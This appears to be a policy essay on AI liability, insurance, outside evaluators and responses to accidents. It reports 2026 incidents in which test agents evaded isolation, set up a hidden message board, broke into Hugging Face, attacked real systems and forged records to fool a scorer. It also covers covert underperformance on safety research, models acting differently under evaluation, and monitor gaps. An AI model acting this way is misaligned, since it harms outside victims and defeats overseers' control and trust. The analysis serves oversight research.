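An AI company can run out of money without causing a catastrophe. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after a series of claims over harm to teenagers. The lawsuits were only one possible cause. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs, while CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive on "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Whatever the cause, anyone with an unpaid claim now has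 to compete with other creditors. The company also planned to auction its users' private chats. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), 42 attorneys general objected that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts and had no safeguards for the people in those conversations.

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes in scenarios where compensation wouldn't be feasible. Nobody could sue after human extinction. After a lesser disaster, the courts might still function, but the loss could exceed what any company or insurer could pay.

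Delay weakens the incentive further. If a company discounts future costs by 10% a year and expects judgment five years after an accident, the $250 million limit has a present value of about $155 million, unless the court adds interest. Executives who expect to have sold their shares by then, or who think AI will have transformed the economy, may discount the damages much more.

### Punitive damages for near misses

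Weil proposes making companies pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe, when a smaller accident reveals them. Courts can already award punitive damages on top of compensation. Weil would let them use such damages to charge a company for the catastrophe its conduct might have caused.

For example, suppose a weakness in a developer's testing creates a 2% annual chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage, and a 0.01% chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe. The developer could pay $50 billion of the $1 trillion, leaving $950 billion uncovered. The expected uncovered harm is 0.01% of $950 billion, or $95 million a year. To make the developer bear that cost through the smaller accident, a court would have to add $95 million divided by 0.02, or $4.75 billion, to the damages for that accident. The prospect of paying this would give the developer a strong reason to fix the weakness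 before either accident occurred.

The size of the award depends almost entirely on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody has measured. Punitive damages would be $475 million if that chance were ten times lower and $47.5 billion, nearly everything the company has, if it were ten times higher. Each side would hire experts to defend its own estimate, and a jury would have to choose between them.

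American law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is more than 47 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts. A statute could also set the rule in advance, so companies could learn what they might owe before the first case.

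In comments on the summary, Weil accepts two further limits. The scheme does little about a catastrophe that comes without smaller accidents first, and companies might focus on preventing the small accidents that trigger payments without doing much about the large risk. To counter the second problem, Weil would scale the award by how much the best precautions against the small accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. Managers would also have a strong incentive to conceal a near miss that could cost $4.75 billion.

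*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulators have meaningful rules. Under current law, their argument is stronger on catastrophic risk, because Weil's view depends on changes that no legislature has made.

### Compulsory insurance

Companies with limited assets have little reason to insure. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on other people. For the developer with $50 billion facing a $1 trillion loss, the share would be 95%.

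Governments could therefore make insurance compulsory. Weil would require more cover for more dangerous models, and a developer could train or release a model only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford. This would bring in a cautious outsider without creating a licensing agency. However, whoever set the required amount of cover would have considerable power, because a high enough requirement would block a model as effectively as an official refusal.

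In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2004) concludes that requiring companies to buy liability insurance tends to make them more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when insurers can't. An insurer can check that a factory has sprinklers and lower the premium. If it can't tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one, it has to charge both developers the same, and each then has less to lose from an accident than it would without insurance. In that case, requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of their own assets may work better, although it could keep small companies out of the market.

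Insurers don't yet seem confident that they can tell how much care a company takes with AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A single flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once, which is much harder for an insurer to absorb than thousands of unrelated car crashes.

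Other companies see a business opportunity in insuring AI risks. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by poorly performing AI tools. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched the same year with a plan to combine insurance with a safety standard and audits. These products mainly protect businesses that use AI. Among developers, OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to the Financial Times. That is 0.03% of the loss in the $1 trillion example.

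### Pooled cover, as in nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with a similar problem. Private insurers wouldn't cover the worst nuclear accidents, and utilities wouldn't build reactors without protection from ruinous claims. Each US nuclear site must now carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator pays up to roughly $160 million per reactor, in yearly installments, whoever was at fault. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. The act caps the industry's liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide how to handle further losses. For the most serious accidents, operators also give up most of their usual defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

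A liability pool for AI would give developers a financial reason to watch one another. Suppose five developers each agree to pay $10 billion after a catastrophe at any of them. If one takes a precaution that cuts its annual chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, each of the other four saves $50 million a year in expected payments. They would have good reason to fund joint inspections, which the AI industry currently lacks.

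Copying the liability cap as well would be a mistake. The developer in the earlier example had $50 billion at stake and would spend up to $250 million on the precaution. If the law limited its liability to its $10 billion share of the pool, it would spend at most $50 million. The pool would have to be in addition to each company's own liability. Even then, five companies contributing $10 billion each would cover only 5% of a $1 trillion loss. A foreign developer or one that releases open-weight models might never join.

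### Safe harbors and bills

A safe harbor protects a company from some claims if it meets a specified standard. Negligence law rewards careful companies, but a developer can't easily predict what a jury will call reasonable. With a safe harbor, the developer would know in advance what standard to meet. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that did not become law that year, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify developers, who could then cite the certificate in their defense if sued over an injury.

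Protecting certified developers from liability works only as well as the standard they must meet. A developer that meets the standard has no further legal reason to take care, even if its engineers discover a danger the standard doesn't cover, and AI standards will go out of date quickly. Certifiers that compete for customers may also become lenient to attract them. A more cautious version would protect certified companies only from punitive damages, or would presume that they took reasonable care unless victims could show that the company knew its precautions were inadequate.

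Some federal bills would limit AI developers' liability, and others would expand it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would protect developers from many claims when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish technical details about the tools. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs and missing warnings. The Senate draft from 2026 would add a federal duty of care.

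The EU has gone further. Its new product-liability rules will treat software, including AI, as a product from December 9, 2026. When technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, courts will be able to presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

### What heavy liability might discourage

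A company pays when its product injures someone but rarely collects from everyone the product helps. A chatbot that gives medical advice might save a hundred patients and harm one, and only the harmed patient will sue. The company may respond by making the chatbot refuse all medical questions. American vaccine makers faced a similar imbalance in the 1980s, and several left the market as lawsuits mounted. In 1986 Congress set up a compensation program, partly to keep the rest in the market. Strict liability would especially burden developers of open-weight models, who can't monitor what users do or withdraw a dangerous version.

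Liability could also make companies less candid. Boone reports that California's attorney general cites OpenAI's own publications in the case against it, including a report that internally deployed agents could disable monitoring and a study finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at a rival company might reasonably advise against publishing similar research. American courts generally don't let claimants use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs, but this protection usually doesn't cover the investigation that led to the repair.

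The argument about useful products is much weaker for accidents during internal testing, because customers lose little if a developer spends more on isolating its experiments. The worry about candor is harder to answer. Legislators could keep voluntary near-miss reports out of civil suits, but that would deprive victims of some of the best evidence.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face, filed on November 16, 2026, is the main test of whether existing law applies to dangerous AI development. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack, so the case avoids the issues about users that complicate the chatbot suits.

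One of California's two legal theories against OpenAI concerns what the company told the public about its safeguards. It relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control. This theory could make voluntary commitments closer to binding, since a company that advertises strict monitoring can face penalties if it doesn't provide it, but it also rewards companies that promise less.

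The other theory is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. The California Attorney General says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Courts have disagreed about nuisance claims against companies that sell harmful products. California courts accepted one against makers of lead paint, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected one over opioids in 2021. The claim against OpenAI may be closer to a traditional nuisance than either, since it concerns harm to outsiders from a company's own activity, like fumes from a factory.

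California's case won't show whether damages can deter a catastrophe, because the state isn't seeking compensation for victims of one. It wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, restitution, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a judge counted only the 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. If the judge also counted misleading statements, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

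OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards and its engagement with the attorney general's office. The reply is a weak defense, though it has some merit as a complaint about fairness. If every lab knows its models may break out of tests, an attack is easier to foresee, and American courts have long held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

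Court orders are probably the most important remedy. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its tests and monitor them continuously, and could supervise compliance for years. Those orders would act as safety rules, but a court with little technical staff would write them after the accident, and they would bind only OpenAI. The company would still decide which models to build. Advocacy groups are seeking much more in a separate suit, filed against five AI companies on November 12 to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). If they won, judges would take over the central decision that light-touch governance leaves to companies.

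California sued four months after the attack, which is fast by legal standards, but by the end of that month OpenAI had released a new frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The state's earlier case against Johnson & Johnson took about six years from filing to the appeal ruling.

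## Outside evaluators

Courts usually hear about a dangerous AI system after it has harmed somebody. An outside evaluator, an independent person or organization that examines a company's models and safety practices, can look for the danger earlier. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of its models before release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside the companies.

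### What an evaluator adds to self-reporting

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a great deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in a confidential version of its report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close to two the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but judged that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning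 threshold.

Evaluators can also reject a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's *Updates* records that outside testers also found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

An evaluator who visits several companies can compare them, which no company can do for itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

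The value of an outside evaluation depends on the evaluator's access, competence, independence and freedom to publish. An evaluator who lacks any one of these can end up reassuring people about a dangerous model.

### What evaluators can see

Amodei and Altman both promised evaluators in September the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work on those terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

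OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine human control. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

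*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. That would make a nervous employee less likely to contact Apollo, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

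OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's promise. That seems right, since Altman had promised more than a pilot, though a pilot is a sensible way to start.

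| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who controls publication | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | METR, but Anthropic can redact sensitive material | Anthropic or METR |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No agreed standard yet | Anthropic or Accenture |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs | The assessors, but OpenAI can seek redactions | The Apollo and Transluce pilots expire; more access needs OpenAI's consent |
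| UK and US government institutes | The government, if the company shares its model | Taxpayers | The government, which also protects trade secrets | The company, by no longer sharing; the government, by cutting funds |
| European AI Office | The European Commission, which can appoint outside experts | The Commission | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | The Commission; a company that refuses risks a fine |

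The government institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They don't need fees from the companies, and they can draw on secret knowledge about weapons that nonprofits don't see. But neither can force a developer to hand over a model, and a government that wants its AI industry to succeed has reasons to avoid bad news about it. The White House has also kept the details of its testing scheme secret, so outsiders can't judge how demanding it is.

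### Competence against independence

People who know how to test frontier models have often worked with the people who build them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges concludes that METR isn't independent, has too few staff, and has only such authority over Anthropic as the company could revoke.

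Outside evaluators can depend on AI companies even when they take no money from them. METR has accepted no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, although its research uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. It has also published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. Still, METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good relations with the companies shaped the process and some of its judgment calls. A company doesn't have to threaten an evaluator to influence it if the evaluator knows that its future access depends on what it reports now.

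Outside evaluators are short of staff. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, but *The situation we are in* quotes a METR staff member who calls it and similar groups "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development.

Accenture, a large consulting firm, could supply many more people. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. However, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture therefore risks losing a client and good terms with a supplier if it writes a harsh report. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet, and it aims to propose,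 by December 15, ways for governments to support evaluators.

Anthropic compares its METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks. Both have desks and passes at the company they examine, but the METR team lacks a bank examiner's authority. A bank examiner reports to a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank can't remove the examiner.

### What the public gets to read

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it decides which material falls into the categories it may redact. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its redaction rights were broader and covered any non-public information. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.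 That is a reasonable concern, since spreading methods for faster AI research could make everyone less safe. Withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader can't tell how much each motive mattered.

METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and describe what was missing. Apollo has a similar right at OpenAI, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

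Transluce's agreement has a more worrying gap. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, even though loss of control could begin with one of them. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will read it, but nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation will.

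Companies also want time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This is one of seven principles that OpenAI set out in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that a company's risk assessment is wrong, since publishing that wouldn't help attackers.

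Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute and nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape control. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could dispute the interpretation, and everyone could see which evaluators were too friendly to the companies. By that standard, a report published with its verdict but without most of its evidence loses much of its value.

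### Why an honest test can mislead

An evaluator with full access and no conflicts of interest can still get the wrong answer. A capability test shows only what the testers managed to get a model to do. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes, notes that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A tester with poor software will therefore underestimate the danger, and a user with better software may later discover capabilities the test missed.

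Testing a model's intentions is harder still. Apollo and OpenAI have shown that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation or oversight. Cotra adds that a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such benchmarks.

If an evaluator runs *n* independent trials and sees no misbehavior, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. After 3,000 clean trials, that upper limit is 1 in 1,000, so a company whose agents perform a million tasks a day could have up to 1,000 incidents a day. If the model recognizes 90% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in them, only the other 300 provide any information, and the limit rises to 1 in 100, or 10,000 incidents a day. The evaluator usually doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognized. If the model recognized all of them, running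 more of the same tests wouldn't help.

Reports also go out of date quickly. METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models came out on November 5, almost four months later. The length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles in about that time.

### When AI does the safety research

Companies are giving AI models a growing share of research, including safety research. A model could do some of this work badly without saying so. Suppose a developer gives a model matched coding tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. The model completes 10% of the graded items when the instructions call the work safety research, and 16% when they call it capabilities research.

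An open refusal would do much less harm than covert underperformance, because the researchers would know to give the job to somebody else. Covert underperformance is harder to notice because research often fails for innocent reasons. METR argued in October that as AI systems start to hide evidence of misbehavior, developers should treat the tools for observing them as critical to security.

A company that judged the AI model in this example by its capabilities work would overestimate its output on the safety tasks by 60%. Wrong conclusions could do more harm than lost output. If an AI model quietly fails to make a good safeguard work, researchers may conclude that the idea is bad and drop it. Meanwhile, the same AI works at full strength on making its successors more capable, so capabilities get further ahead of safety knowledge. That gap creates the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

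Companies that rely on AI for safety work need to check the AI's work separately. They could mix in problems whose answers they already know, give the AI the same task with different stated purposes and compare the results, and have people or another developer's model repeat the most important experiments. Outside evaluators need the same precautions because they also use AI models from the companies they assess.

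### Licensed verifiers and regulatory markets

Some reformers would create a profession of licensed private verifiers. The most developed version is the "regulatory market" proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the subject. Under this plan, a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks their results and can withdraw their licenses.

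The plan has two attractions. Private regulators could pay the salaries good AI researchers expect and change their methods faster than an agency can change a rule. Elected officials, not companies, would decide how much risk the public should bear. But if a company needed its private regulator's consent to release a model, the plan would amount to licensing.

An obvious objection to outside evaluators is that companies will hire the most lenient ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. More competition doesn't necessarily help. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch grew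 into a third large agency, the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and worse at predicting default. Financial auditing has the same weakness. *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) concluded from British data that companies got more favorable audit reports through their decisions to keep or replace auditors.

Honest auditors don't solve this problem if the company can pick among their reports. Suppose that half of all models are unsafe, and that each auditor independently gives the right verdict 80% of the time. A favorable report from a single auditor raises the chance that the model is safe from 50% to 80%. But if the company consults five auditors and publishes only a favorable report, an unsafe model gets at least one with probability 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%, and a safe one almost always does. The published report then raises the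 chance of safety only to about 60%. In the earlier game between two companies, that is too little to persuade a careful company that its rival is being careful too.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a way to make outside evaluators more reliable. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported dirty plants as clean. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random to some of the plants, pay them a fixed fee from a central pool, and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants polluted less. Because the changes were made together, it is hard to tell which mattered most. It is also much easier to recheck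 a smoke reading than an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, though a second team could repeat an AI evaluator's tests.

### A check without a veto

The Gujarat result suggests that AI companies should stop choosing and paying their own evaluators. A law could require every large developer to admit evaluators whom a public body assigns from an approved list, and to pay for them through a levy. A levy of 0.1% of 2025 revenue would have raised about $13 million from OpenAI and $400 million from Alphabet, several times what METR raised in six months. Companies could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest, but couldn't dismiss one for an unwelcome report.

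The evaluators would need to see internal models as well as public ones, and to talk to any employee without needing the company's permission. California could help by extending SB 53's whistleblower protections to staff who report a danger to the evaluators. The full report should go to an official with the expertise to understand it and the power to fine a company for obstruction or false statements. That official, not the company, should settle disputes about what to redact from the public version. The evaluators should have to notify the official of any urgent danger within days.

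A company could still release a model against the evaluators' advice, so their review would not amount to state approval. The company would have to publish its reasons, and if the model then hurt people, the victims' lawyers could show a jury the dated warning. Insurers could also charge more because of the warning. These pressures would be much stronger than those in the current pilots, where a company can let an agreement lapse and find another evaluator. They would work best on dangers that evaluators can demonstrate and that would cause losses the company could afford to cover. A developer that believed its evaluators were wrong about a catastrophic risk could still release the model, and nobody would have the authority to stop it in time.

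## How companies and governments respond to accidents

When nobody has the authority to stop a dangerous model in time, people have to learn from small accidents before a large one happens. That means noticing each accident, telling the people who need to know, finding out why it happened, fixing the cause and penalizing anyone at fault. Airlines became very safe partly by doing this after crashes and near misses, with independent government investigators. In 2026, AI models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outsiders' computer systems during tests, which gave the AI industry its most serious chance so far to show that it can learn from accidents in the same way.

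### Noticing the accident

OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". The company meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
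| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for others in software they share, the start of an unauthorized message board |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices |
| July 4–8 | Agents overload the shared software; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing; agents rebuild the board and get back online |
| July 10–12 | Agents find login details for Hugging Face and break into its servers |
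| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 19–20 | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

More than seven weeks passed between the first sighting and the alert. The people who led the response in early July did not understand what the other team had seen. They treated the overload as a security fault and happened to erase the message board while repairing the damage. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests, and Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

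Anthropic took longer to discover its incidents. It began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and within a day found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April. In one incident, a model reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

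Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test in May, according to a news report that Willison (2026) quotes, but Google confirmed this only in September. The report adds that Irregular, the contractor running the test, was involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If Anthropic had caught its January incident at the time, it could have warned the other companies roughly four months before OpenAI's agents first went online without permission.

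### Telling other people

OpenAI publicly disclosed its incident two days after its security alert, and Anthropic disclosed its own a week after it started searching its records. The law did not clearly require either company to do so, since California officials decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, which is the best evidence from the episode that voluntary disclosure can work. Without the announcement, the three victims might never have learned that anyone had broken in.

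Other companies said much less. Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, described the company's statement as "very brief and vague". Meta told Fortune that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective. With no common rule, each company decides how much to disclose and when, and a company that discloses little gives its critics less information to use against it.

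### Finding the cause

The first explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic both needed serious correction. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had obtained the flag honestly. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

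The incident was also much larger than the first announcement suggested. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had started with impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents recognized that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

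Anthropic wrote on July 30 that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. Its prompts had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. On September 9 it reported that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their targets were real. Researchers replayed the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model usually attacked anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The UK's AI Security Institute had meanwhile reported unauthorized actions by the same model in a test where it was supposed to have internet access, so the configuration mistake can't be the whole explanation.

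If a bad configuration were the only cause of an accident, a company could fix the problem by sealing its test environments. But a model that disregards evidence of real harm could cause harm anywhere it has access to real systems.

The outside investigation of OpenAI had tight limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out the training runs where the trouble began. It could also redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important beyond what they describe in the report. They did not assess OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned fixes. They also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records that the test agents had created, mostly as small experiments in fooling the scorer.

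METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader who commented on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also wants investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. If companies won't volunteer, the reader wants the law to require this above a set level of severity. Anthropic has since offered METR better terms than OpenAI did, with an initial eight weeks and permission for employees to share confidential information, but a company with more to hide could offer worse terms.

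### Fixing it

Both companies made sacrifices. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning in all training and tests that let them use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

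Anthropic briefly stopped its own hacking tests and paused those by outside partners on unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new system that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that an environment is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable, and tell the model what it may not do. A prohibition such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody leaves a connection open by mistake, when the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false.

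These measures would probably have prevented most of the incidents, but they don't fully remove the underlying behavior. In a simulation of the task that went wrong, Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models about 30%. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

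Part of the problem starts in training. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and that training then reinforced it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that allowed cheating, and in simulations the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic had known about the danger for some time. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems, but its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

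The July attack also confirmed an earlier finding, summarized in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Developers had that finding and their own evidence about cheating, yet they made the largest changes only after outsiders had suffered a break-in.

The response is therefore better than critics of self-regulation might have expected, but still not good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed embarrassing facts, let outsiders in and changed how they work. But four companies had similar failures within a few months, partly because they use similar training methods and the same contractor. The most serious consequence so far is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the court has not yet ruled.

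### Whether this is fast enough

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that METR's "time horizon" doubles every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/3.6</sup> over a delay of *t* months, or about tenfold over a year.

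| Response | Delay | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published fixes, after its alert | 1.2 months | 1.3 times |
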